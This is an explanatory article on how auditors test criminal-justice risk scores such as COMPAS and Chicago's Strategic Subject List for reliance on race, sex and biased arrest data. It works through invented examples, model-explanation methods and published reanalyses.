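# Using model explanations to audit criminal-justice risk tools for reliance on race, sex and biased data

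## What a risk tool is, and what it means for one to rely on race or sex

A risk tool is a formula or statistical model that turns facts about a person into a score for the chance of a new offence, a new arrest or a missed court date. These facts are the tool's features. Nearly every tool uses age and criminal record, and some add employment, housing or family circumstances. The score is a number, or a band such as "low" or "high". According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, American judges consult these scores when deciding bail and sometimes when sentencing, and parole boards consult them when deciding release. Probation services use them too. One common probation tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, has 54 items, according to Yang and Dobbie's (2020) survey of the field, *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*.

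Some tools are simple enough to score by hand. The Public Safety Assessment, which courts use before trial, has nine inputs and a public points table. In Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the part that predicts a new arrest gives 2 points for being 22 or younger, 3 for a pending charge, 2 for an earlier sentence to incarceration, and smaller amounts for past convictions and recent missed hearings. The total runs from 0 to 13 and converts to a scale from 1 to 6. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and one conviction for a non-violent misdemeanour has 6 points, which converts to a scaled score of 4. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, each locality draws up a table that matches scores to release conditions, and the judge makes the final decision.

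Such a score usually predicts an event in official records. Courts want to know about future offending, but nobody observes offending directly, so developers train and test their tools on rearrest, reconviction or reincarceration, as *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) points out. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further, arguing that there are no reliable figures on who commits crimes, only figures on who gets arrested.

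### Three questions about one invented formula

Suppose a county scores its defendants like this:

- 2 points for anyone under 25;
- 1 point for each prior arrest, counting at most three;
- 1 further point for each of those arrests if the person lives in the North district.

Totals run from 0 to 8. County staff chose the points by fitting them to records of later arrests. The form has no entry for race or sex, which are protected characteristics, meaning traits for which the law restricts unequal treatment. An auditor who asks whether the formula still depends on race could mean three different things.

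**Direct reliance** means that the output changes when the protected characteristic alone changes. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the formal condition for its absence in decisions. The equivalent condition for scores is that s(x) = s(x′) for any two people x and x′ who match on every unprotected feature. The county's formula meets this condition for race because race is not an input. The tools in general use also meet it, since Yang and Dobbie found that all the common ones leave race out. Tools vary in whether they include sex, and the one Virginia uses in sentencing non-violent offenders does. Virginia's sentencing commission had also found race highly predictive of reoffending, but excluded it knowing that the tool would lose some accuracy.

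**Indirect reliance** means that the protected characteristic affects the output through proxies, which are features that carry information about it. Suppose 80% of the county's Black defendants and 20% of its white defendants live in the North district. Among people aged 30 with two prior arrests, those in the North get 4 points and those elsewhere get 2. The Black defendants in this group then average 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 points and the white defendants 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4. Because age and record are equal, the whole gap of 1.2 points comes from the address. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing black-box models for indirect influence*, illustrate the same mechanism with redlining, in which American mortgage lenders excluded race from the decision but used postcodes, which largely reveal race in a segregated city.

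If the county had once included race and then deleted it, refitting the tool could have moved some of race's weight onto the address. Deleting the address as well may still leave other proxies. In data from New York City's pretrial system, Yang and Dobbie found that every commonly used input correlated with race, including the current charge and the criminal record. The criminal record is also the input people accept most readily. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) asked 234 Americans what a risk tool should use, and 91.5% accepted criminal history, compared with 35.5% for age, 17.5% for sex and 6.0% for race. An auditor will nearly always find a correlation between an input and race, so the correlation alone is a weak finding. The useful result is how much the proxy changes the score, and for whom.

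**Inherited data bias** is a distortion in the training records that the model learns as if it were fact. Suppose that people in both parts of the county offend equally often, but police make an arrest for half of offences in the North and a quarter elsewhere. A 30-year-old who has committed four offences will have, on average, two arrests in the North and one elsewhere. For the same conduct, the formula gives 4 points to the person in the North and 1 point to the person elsewhere. Without the address item, the scores would be closer, at 2 and 1, but still unequal because the arrest count is itself distorted.

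The distortion can even reverse the ranking. If two people each have two arrests, then at those arrest rates the North resident has committed about four offences and the other person about eight, yet the North resident gets twice the points. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, analysed this situation with simulated data in which arrests depended on both behaviour and neighbourhood. Adding neighbourhood to the model always improved its predictions of arrest, but made its predictions of behaviour worse where neighbourhood had little influence on behaviour. They also showed that, in models where a feature enters linearly, it should be left out if, with the other features held equal, it correlates with recorded arrest in one direction and with true offending in the other. An analyst can compute only the correlation with arrest,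 and has to infer the correlation with offending from assumptions about how people behave and how police work.

The county's formula therefore passes the test for direct reliance, which is all that deleting a race column could ensure, but fails the other two. An audit of reliance establishes what drives the score. Its findings inform the legal and moral question of whether those factors should drive it, but can't answer that question. For example, Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that relying directly on sex can be fairer. In many jurisdictions women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a formula that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Wisconsin uses sex-specific tools for that reason.

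### Why error rates are a separate matter

Much of the public argument about risk tools concerns a different quantity, the false positive rate. A group's false positive rate is the share of its members who were labelled high risk, among those who did not reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared this rate for Black and white defendants in its study of COMPAS, a commercial tool used in many American states. Such a comparison measures the tool's results but does not identify which feature produced them.

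The two kinds of audit can give different results because a score that doesn't use group membership can still have unequal error rates. Suppose a score gives each defendant's true chance of reoffending, and a court labels everyone with a 60% chance as high risk. In group A, 100 people have a 20% chance and 100 have a 60% chance. In group B, 150 people have a 20% chance and 50 have a 60% chance. In group A, 120 people do not reoffend, and 40 of them were labeled high risk, a false positive rate of 33%. In group B, 140 do not reoffend, and 20 of them were labeled high risk, a rate of 14%. The rates differ because the groups contain different mixes of risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality and conclude that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination.

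A court could equalise the false positive rates in this example by setting a different threshold for each group, but the labels would then depend directly on group membership. Whether error rates are equal therefore doesn't show whether a tool relies directly on group membership.

Error rates also inherit the faults in the records used to compute them. If the outcome is rearrest, a "false positive" is someone flagged as high risk whom police did not arrest again, even if that person reoffended. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) warns that a tool may look fair as a predictor of rearrest but be unfair, by the same measure, as a predictor of reoffending. Matching people on their records does not fix this problem. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) notes that where arrest rates differ between groups, people with equal arrest histories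 may differ considerably in how much they offend, so comparing them can make a tool seem less biased than it is.

### How a score moves: ICE curves, partial dependence and interaction

To find out what drives a score, auditors use post-hoc explanations, which are descriptions of a finished model's behaviour computed from its inputs and outputs. The basic kind is the feature effect, which is how the prediction changes as one feature changes. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which plots this effect for one person at a time. The auditor takes a real person's data, sets one feature to each of its possible values while keeping the others fixed, and records the model's prediction each time.

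The table does this for four invented defendants in the invented county, varying the number of prior arrests. The last four columns of each row, read from left to right, give one ICE curve.

| Person | Age | District | Prior arrests | Actual score | Score with 0 arrests | With 1 | With 2 | With 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 22 | North | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Ben | 40 | North | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
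| Carl | 23 | South | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Dina | 35 | South | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average (partial dependence) | | | | | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 |

The curves describe the formula and not a choice open to the defendant, since Anna cannot undo an arrest.

The bottom row is the partial dependence of the score on prior arrests: the average of all the ICE curves, taken point by point. Write f for the model, z for the value at which the auditor sets the chosen feature, and rᵢ for all the other features of person i. The ICE curve of person i is f(z, rᵢ), and for n people

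PD(z) = (1/n) × [f(z, r₁) + f(z, r₂) + … + f(z, rₙ)].

With one arrest, for example, PD(1) = (4 + 2 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 2.5.

Each arrest adds 1.5 points on average, but it adds 2 points for Anna and Ben and 1 point for Carl and Dina. The effects differ because the formula contains an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. If a feature has no interactions, the model is the sum of a part that depends only on that feature and a part that depends only on the others, f(x) = h(xⱼ) + g(all other features), and all ICE curves for the feature have the same shape at different heights. Anna's and Ben's curves have the same shape, with Anna's 2 points higher throughout, so age and arrests do not interact. Anna's and Carl's curves differ in steepness, so arrests and district do interact. For smooth models, *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature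 Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) cites a definition by the statisticians Friedman and Popescu. Two features interact if the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xⱼ∂xₖ, squared and averaged over the population, is greater than zero. This means that the slope along one feature changes somewhere as the other feature changes.

Interactions matter to an auditor looking for proxies. Changing only the district, from South to North, raises the score by 1 point for someone with Anna's record, by 2 with Ben's and by 3 with Dina's. It adds nothing with Carl's, because he has no arrests to multiply, so an auditor who tested only Carl would have concluded that district doesn't affect the score.

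Averages can mislead even more. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which one feature strongly raised or lowered the outcome, depending on whether another feature was positive or negative, and fitted a standard machine-learning model. The partial dependence curve was nearly flat, as if the feature did not matter, while the ICE curves showed two groups of lines running in opposite directions. The same could happen with sex if a tool added a point for women with a prior arrest and subtracted one for women without, in a population where half have a prior arrest. Switching the sex entry from male to female would change every individual score, but the average change would be zero. Herbinger and colleagues see the greatest danger where a model has learned a bias from its data, because the individual curves may show the bias while the average hides it.

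If a model takes race or sex as an input, an ICE curve for that input tests for direct reliance. Showing indirect reliance requires both an ICE curve for the suspected proxy and figures on how the proxy is distributed between the groups. Neither curve can detect bias inherited from the data, because a given formula behaves the same way whether or not the records behind it were sound.

### What the auditor is allowed to see

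How many of these questions an auditor can answer depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets an auditor choose inputs and see the outputs, from white-box access to the model's full inner workings and "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data and documentation. Auditors of risk tools have often had less than any of these, only a list of scores the tool gave to real people and some facts about those people.

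| Access | Direct reliance | Indirect reliance | Inherited data bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | Hints: similar people can be compared, but unseen inputs may explain a gap | Gaps between groups show, their route through the model does not | Not from the scores |
| Right to query the model | Yes: change the one entry and compare | Yes, given a sample of people whose race or sex is known | Not from queries |
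| Full formula and training data | Yes, by reading or running the formula | Yes, if the data record race or sex | In part: the auditor can see what the target was and how staff recorded it |

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that any audit should at minimum include the right to query the model. The same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, so they hold that only tests on the finished model give firm evidence about the one in use. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that this minimum is not enough, because queries cannot cover all possible inputs, the findings depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of trying, and faults in the data can be traced only with access to the data. The objection about coverage matters more for some tools than for others. The county's formula distinguishes two age groups, four arrest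 counts and two districts, so an auditor can run all 16 cases, but COMPAS draws on a 137-item questionnaire. Auditors who have only scores tend to end up arguing about method, and *Access Denied* (2025) attributes such disputes largely to the limited access.

Querying a model can reveal indirect reliance on race even when race is not one of its inputs. Adler and colleagues change the other features in a data set just enough that they no longer predict race. They then run the unchanged model on the altered data and measure race's influence by how much accuracy falls. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded outcome, so any flaws in that record also affect the measure.

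Even the full formula and all the training data are not enough to identify bias inherited from the data, because neither includes offences that never led to an arrest. The auditor also needs evidence from outside the justice system. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* uses two national surveys, one on drug use and one on crime victimisation, to estimate how much whole groups offend. Its authors consider it essentially impossible to estimate this for a single defendant.

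## COMPAS judged from its published scores: ProPublica and the reanalysis by age

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a set of risk and needs scales sold by the American company Northpointe, which now does business as equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most people entering jail answer the COMPAS questionnaire. Each defendant assessed before trial receives at least three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending, violent reoffending and missing court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The software produces each score by ranking a raw score with decimals against a local population.

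The company keeps the exact calculation secret. In 2016 it gave ProPublica the basics, including the fact that education and employment count, but withheld the rest as proprietary. Its guide for practitioners goes a little further. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce the guide's equation for the violence score, which amounts to this:

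raw score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The guide does not give the weights w. The last three terms are subscales that each condense several questionnaire answers into one number. The general reoffending score also uses the two ages and the vocation and education subscale, along with subscales for criminal involvement and substance abuse. Neither outline has a term for race or sex, so the dispute over COMPAS is mainly about indirect reliance.

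Critics often describe COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, the length of its questionnaire. The company equivant rejected that figure in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), stating that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the 137 items assess needs. Rudin and colleagues count 26 items that feed the subscales of the violence score. The counts of six and 26 are compatible if equivant treats a whole subscale as one input. An auditor looking for proxies still needs the individual items, because a subscale on work and education may combine a dozen facts that differ between racial groups.

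### The Broward County data

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters built their data. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to criminal records from the county clerk's website, and added jail and prison records. ProPublica published all of this data. The file on reoffending within two years, which the tutorial *Predicting Crime* uses, has 7,214 rows and 53 columns, including the scores, age, sex and race. The published data don't include the questionnaire answers, and outside auditors can't query the model.

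The data have several flaws. The reporters checked 400 random cases and found that in 3.75% of them the score was matched to the wrong criminal record. The race categories come from the sheriff's office, which treats Hispanic as a race. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, add that the two-year window includes arrests made after the original case had closed, even though any new arrest at that point would call for a new assessment. They also suspect that ProPublica removed many people with high scores when it excluded those in custody.

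*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified the most consequential mistake, which had gone unnoticed for three years. The records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could be followed for two years, but ProPublica excluded only those without a new arrest. The file therefore contained 998 too many reoffenders. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

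### Error rates by race

In its first analysis, ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending and counted the mistakes. The table shows its counts, with Barenstein's correction in the last row.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
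| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (low scores among those with a new arrest) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrests among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |
| The same share in Barenstein's corrected file | 55% | 49% |

The false positive rates, 805 out of 1,795 for Black defendants and 349 out of 1,488 for white defendants, became one of the best-known findings about any risk tool. Barenstein's correction doesn't change them, because they are calculated only from people without a new arrest.

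Northpointe responded with other measures from the same table. According to Barenstein, the company stressed that overall accuracy was similar for the two groups, and compared how often each label was wrong. Of the people with a medium or high score, 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, which gives no sign that Black defendants were labelled more harshly. An analysis in The Washington Post (2016) found that at each of the ten score levels, Black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend.

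Both sets of figures can be right because the groups differ in their mix of recorded risk, as in the earlier invented example of groups A and B. In Barenstein's corrected file, 43% of Black and 30% of white defendants had a new arrest within two years. However, Northpointe's defence is only as sound as the arrest records it relies on.

In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS itself. The error rates alone do not show whether COMPAS relies on race. Rudin and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple model that uses only age, predicting a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and for nobody else. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so the model flags more Black defendants, both correctly and incorrectly. Its false positive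 rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants.

In their abstract, Rudin and colleagues call the age rule as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. This overstates the result, since the corresponding gaps for COMPAS are 21 and 20 points, and they acknowledge in the body of the article that COMPAS seems more unfair than age. They also cite a short rule, using age and the number of prior offences, whose gaps do match those of COMPAS. These comparisons do not establish whether COMPAS's own gaps arose through age and record alone.

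### What the race coefficient measures

ProPublica's second analysis came closer to testing reliance. The reporters used logistic regression on data from 6,172 defendants to estimate how each of six factors changed the odds of getting a medium or high score rather than a low one. The factors were race, sex, age (under 25, 25 to 45, or over 45), number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, and whether the person reoffended within two years. In this sample, 45.5% reoffended, so it probably contains the same surplus of reoffenders that Barenstein found.

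The coefficient for being Black was 0.477, with a standard error of 0.069. Since e^0.477 is 1.61, the odds of a medium or high score were 61% higher for a Black defendant than for a white defendant who matched on the other factors. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported this as "45 percent more likely", which compares probabilities for a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge and no prior or later offences. Under the regression, his chance of a medium or high score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. With five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, making such a score 26% more likely if he is Black. If he is also under 25, they are 76% and 83%, and the relative difference falls to 10%. For the violence score, the coefficient was larger, 0.659, which the article reported as 77% more likely.

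Angwin and colleagues wrote that the test had "isolated the effect of race". The regression did not do that, because it did not include every other factor that affects the score in the right functional form.

Suppose a tool uses age, criminal record and employment, adding 1 point for anyone out of work. An auditor has data on age and record but not on employment. Among defendants of the same age and record, 40% of the Black defendants and 20% of the white defendants are out of work. The Black defendants score 0.2 points higher on average, and a regression on race, age and record gives race a coefficient of 0.2. The regression would give the same coefficient if the tool ignored employment and added 0.2 points for being Black. The auditor therefore can't tell from the coefficient whether the tool relies on race directly or on a proxy missing from the auditor's data.

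Such a coefficient is still useful because, in the example, it correctly reveals indirect reliance through employment, which Northpointe had confirmed COMPAS uses. But errors in how the auditor handles the factors that are in the data also distort a race coefficient, and this is the more damaging problem. If Black defendants within an age group are younger on average than white ones, and the tool gives higher scores to younger people, part of the age effect appears as an effect of race.

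ProPublica's regression also controls for later offending, which no tool can use as an input because it happens after the score is assigned. This makes the regression harder to interpret, because it mixes the question of what drives the score with the question of whether people with the same recorded outcome receive different scores.

The same caution applies to the coefficient for sex. Women were 19.4% more likely than comparable men to get a medium or high score, although a smaller share of them reoffended. Among people with a high score, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. Corbett-Davies and Goel expect a formula that ignores sex to overstate women's risk in this way. Northpointe offers a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

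### Taking age out of the score

Rudin and colleagues looked for a method that would work even with most of the inputs missing. They started from the guide's outline, in which only age and age at first arrest can lower a raw score, while each subscale either raises it or adds nothing. The lowest raw score among 30-year-olds should therefore belong to someone who was first arrested at 30 and has the minimum value on every subscale. That score reflects age alone. If such people exist at most ages, the lower edge of a plot of raw scores against age shows how COMPAS depends on age.

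The researchers could only partly check this assumption. At most ages, they found people with no criminal history and a first arrest at their current age. But they had no data on the 12 vocation and education items or the 10 substance abuse items, so they had to assume that the lowest values on those items are common too.

If the guide's equation were literally true, the lower edge would be a straight line. It curves. After removing fewer than ten people whose ages looked wrong, Rudin and colleagues fitted three straight segments to the edge for the general score:

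- f(age) = −0.056 × age − 0.181 up to age 33.27;
- f(age) = −0.033 × age − 0.961 from there to 49.82;
- f(age) = −0.021 × age − 1.534 above that.

An extra year of age lowers the raw score by 0.056 at age 25 but by 0.021 at age 55. The violence score falls fastest among the youngest people, by 0.205 a year up to about age 22.

The curve shows why ProPublica's three age groups were too coarse. Within the middle group, f falls from −1.58 at age 25 to −2.45 at age 45, but the regression treats everyone in the group as the same age. If the Black defendants in this group were all 30 and the white defendants all 35, age alone would make the Black defendants' scores 0.26 points higher, and the regression would attribute that difference to race.

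Accounting for age also changes how to read the two cases that open *Machine Bias*. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, scored 8 after taking a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery, scored 3 after shoplifting. On the fitted curve, their difference in age alone accounts for a gap of 1.1 raw points. The two cases may still show that COMPAS gives too little weight to a serious record, but they do not isolate the effect of race.

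Rudin and colleagues then subtracted f(age) from each person's raw score and trained four types of model to predict the remainder from criminal-history items, first without race and then with it. If COMPAS depended on race through anything other than age and criminal history, adding race should improve the predictions. The table shows the root mean square error, a measure of the typical size of the prediction errors, in raw-score points.

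| Type of model | General score, without race | General score, with race | Violence score, without race | Violence score, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.573 | 0.562 | 0.472 | 0.464 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 0.460 | 0.447 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 0.452 | 0.443 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 0.462 | 0.447 |

The errors hardly changed, so Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once one accounts for age and criminal history. They argued that ProPublica's claim rested on a mistaken assumption about age.

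The table supports a weaker claim than that. Including race lowers the error in all eight comparisons, by about 2 to 3%, and even a small fall can accompany a difference in scores between groups that matters to defendants. Suppose half the defendants are Black, roughly as in ProPublica's sample, and that their remainders differ by d points on average from those of other defendants with the same record. Including race then lowers the mean squared error by about d²/4. For the linear model of the general score, the squared error falls from 0.328 to 0.316, which makes d about 0.22. On the researchers' curve, a four-year difference in age changes the score by about that much for someone under 33. This estimate is rough and does not give the direction of the gap, and unseen answers about work or drugs could account for the gap.

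Definitions of reliance also differ. Rudin and colleagues treat age as a legitimate explanation, arguing that neither race nor age causes the other. But Black defendants in the Broward data tend to be younger, so age carries information about race, which makes it a proxy by the definition used for the county's formula. Criminal record is another proxy. ProPublica and its critics both held it fixed, so neither analysis measures how much of race's influence passes through it.

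### Northpointe's objections to the reanalysis

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe, and *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes and answers their main points. On age, Jackson and Mendoza wrote that the guide's description was "clearly informal" and that the transformation of variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues replied that the guide prints an equation. Northpointe's response helps Rudin and colleagues' case, because Jackson and Mendoza defend the guide's wording but do not insist that the score is linear in age.

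A stronger objection concerns how Rudin and colleagues checked that they had removed the whole effect of age. They predicted the remainder with and without age as a feature and found almost no difference, but Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that age at first arrest stayed in the data both times. Nobody can be younger than they were at their first arrest, so that feature carries a good deal of information about current age, and a model without the age column could partly reconstruct it. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for a dependence on age at first arrest and found none. That does not fully answer the objection, because the feature could be a proxy for current age. Any age effect left in the remainder could also explain some of the small improvement from adding race.

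The company's third point concerned criminal history. In their original article, Rudin and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find that it explained little of the remainder. Jackson and Mendoza noted that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges, and one arrest can produce several charges. When Rudin and colleagues redid the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer lower edge and accepted that cleaner data might show that the score depends on criminal history. Their claim that COMPAS gives criminal history little weight is therefore the least secure part of the reanalysis.

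### Low scores for people with long records

Rudin and colleagues also searched for scores that looked wrong. They list 17 people, with names changed, who had violence scores of 1 to 4 despite serious records. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, had a score of 1. Another man with a score of 1 had nine arrests and prior charges that included attempted murder, and was later charged with kidnapping and armed sexual battery. In the guide's outline, only age can offset a long record, so the researchers inferred that staff had entered some inputs wrongly or left them out.

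They argue that errors must be common on such a long form. With an error rate of 1% per item, a form with 137 items would have 1.4 mistakes on average. But if only 26 items are used in the violence score, about 23% of people would have a mistake in at least one of them. The company's distinction between risk items and needs items therefore matters, though many scores could still be affected by errors.

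The mistakes may also lie in the auditors' data. ProPublica had featured a white man, Gregory Lugo, with a score of 1 and what it described as three drunk-driving offences and a battery. Rudin and colleagues found only two cases with drunk-driving charges in the clerk's database, both from the same day. Their own list may contain similar errors, since it draws on much the same records. If 3.75% of matches are wrong, about 270 people in the two-year file have someone else's record, which is more than enough to produce 17 strange cases. Other low scores result from the design of COMPAS, which leaves out the current charge. A man charged with kidnapping therefore received a 1 because he had no earlier record.

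### What remained hidden in the formula

Nobody in the dispute produced evidence that COMPAS takes race as an input. Black defendants in Broward County did get higher scores, partly because they were younger. How much of the difference comes from the questions on work, education and drug use is unknown. It could be a large share, since the race coefficient in ProPublica's regression could reflect those answers. The small gains in the reanalysis suggest a smaller share, but they depend on an estimated age curve and an imperfect criminal record. For the general score, the auditors lacked 22 of the 26 questionnaire items behind the subscales. Researchers have also trained transparent copies of COMPAS on the same data, but Rudin and colleagues object that these copies, too, can attribute to age or race the effect of answers missing from the data.

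With the formula and the answers, an auditor could recompute every defendant's score with the vocation and education subscale set to the same value, and measure how much the gap between Black and white defendants' scores narrows. Jackson and Mendoza wrote that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. If that is right, Broward County could have run this test itself, though defendants could not. In Wisconsin, where the *Loomis* case challenged the use of COMPAS at sentencing, the report to the judge must state that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors.

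## Transparent copies of secret scores: COMPAS and the Chicago police list

An auditor who can neither read a formula nor query it can train a new model to imitate its scores and study that model instead. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, did this for COMPAS and for the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The method requires only a data set with each person's score, some of their features and what later happened.

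### Two models made of curves

The auditor trains two models on the same people with the same features. The first is a copy, which learns to reproduce the secret score. If sᵢ is the score of person i and ŝᵢ is the copy's prediction, training makes the average squared error over n people as small as possible:

(1/n) × [(s₁ − ŝ₁)² + (s₂ − ŝ₂)² + … + (sₙ − ŝₙ)²]

The second is an outcome model. It never receives the score, and learns instead to predict the recorded event, such as a new arrest.

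Both are generalised additive models, which are sums of curves:

prediction = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + hₚ(xₚ)

Here h₀ is a constant, and each curve h shows how much one feature adds to or subtracts from the prediction at each of its values. Anyone can work out a prediction by reading the height of each curve and adding them up. Tan and colleagues build every curve from many small decision trees, so it can bend or jump where a regression would force a straight line. They can also add pairwise terms, hⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ), for interactions.

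This form also makes the two models easy to compare, because the auditor can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's. There is no obvious way to do that with two decision trees or two neural networks.

The curves must first be on a common scale. The outcome model adds up log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of the event. COMPAS scores rise roughly in a straight line with the log odds of reoffending, so Tan and colleagues could use them as they were. The Chicago scores needed adjusting because the share of people involved in a shooting hardly changed for scores up to about 350 and then rose sharply. The researchers stretched the scale with a fitted curve that kept everyone in the same order. An earlier version of the work, *Auditing Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation With Side Information* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017), also rescaled the two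 models so that their predictions had the same spread. With this rescaling, a score that exaggerated the effect of every feature by the same proportion would show no gap.

Some gaps between the curves arise by chance. To estimate how large these are, the researchers retrained both models on many random splits of the data and measured how much the gaps varied. They treat a gap as real where its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Each interval covers only a single value, such as age 50, so an auditor who checks sixty ages should expect a few false alarms, although the method tends to overstate the variation, which makes them rarer.

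### Reading a gap between the curves

Suppose an auditor has trained both models for an invented secret score and converted the curves to percentage points of risk.

| People compared, other features equal | Copy of the score | Outcome model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black rather than white | +15 | +10 | +5 |
| Under 25 rather than older | +12 | +20 | −8 |
| Three prior arrests rather than none | +25 | +25 | 0 |

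The score rates a Black defendant 15 points higher than a white defendant of the same age and record, but the arrest data support a difference of only 10. The score also understates young people's extra risk by 8 points, while its treatment of prior arrests matches the data.

Suppose that, at equal age and record, 40% of both groups reoffend, but police arrest three-quarters of the Black reoffenders and half of the white ones. The data would show new arrests for 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants, so the outcome model's 10-point difference would come entirely from policing. Judged by actual reoffending, the score is 15 points too harsh on Black defendants relative to white ones, but comparing the two models reveals only 5 of those points. If the score had followed the arrest data exactly, both models would show +10 and the gap would be zero. The method can detect only differences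 between the score and the outcome data, so it misses any bias they share.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose inputs they knew. One was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. They used it to score 126,457 stops from 2012 and trained a copy on 40 features. The copy recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other features zero weight. This was an easy test because the formula is a simple sum.

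Chicago police began using risk scores in 2012, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the models and calculated the scores, and federal grants of $3.8 million paid for development. The score predicted whether someone would be the victim or the offender in a shooting within the next 18 months. Everyone arrested at least once in the previous four years received a score, even if the arrest was for a non-violent misdemeanour, and by July 2018 the list covered 399,412 people. It left out people who had been shot but never arrested, because police records gave victims no identifying number.

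One police programme used the scores to connect people at risk with social services, but those it notified could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. Another sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders and let district commanders count the score as one of ten criteria. From March 2015, officers also mentioned scores in arrest reports.

The fifth version of the model had eight inputs:

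- age at the latest arrest;
- times shot;
- times a victim of aggravated battery or assault;
- arrests for violence;
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon;
- narcotics arrests;
- gang affiliation;
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling.

The city's published data for 2012 to 2016 contained 16 features, and police stated that the score used only eight of them. Tan and colleagues gave the copy all 16 to test whether it would rely on only those eight. The curves for the eight stated inputs had clear shapes, and those for the other eight, including race and sex, were flat, matching the police's statement. On the list's scale of 0 to 500, the copy's typical error was 16.5 points with pairwise terms and 17.2 without. A random forest, which is harder to read, did somewhat better at 14.0. The outcome model had an AUC of 0.95, which means that 95% of the time it gives a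 higher risk to a randomly chosen person who was involved in a shooting than to a randomly chosen person who was not.

This is good evidence that the Chicago score did not rely directly on race or sex. The outcome model used the eight features that the score ignored, so its curves for those features differ from the copy's. Such a gap may appear because a department left race out of its tool on purpose, and is not a fault in itself.

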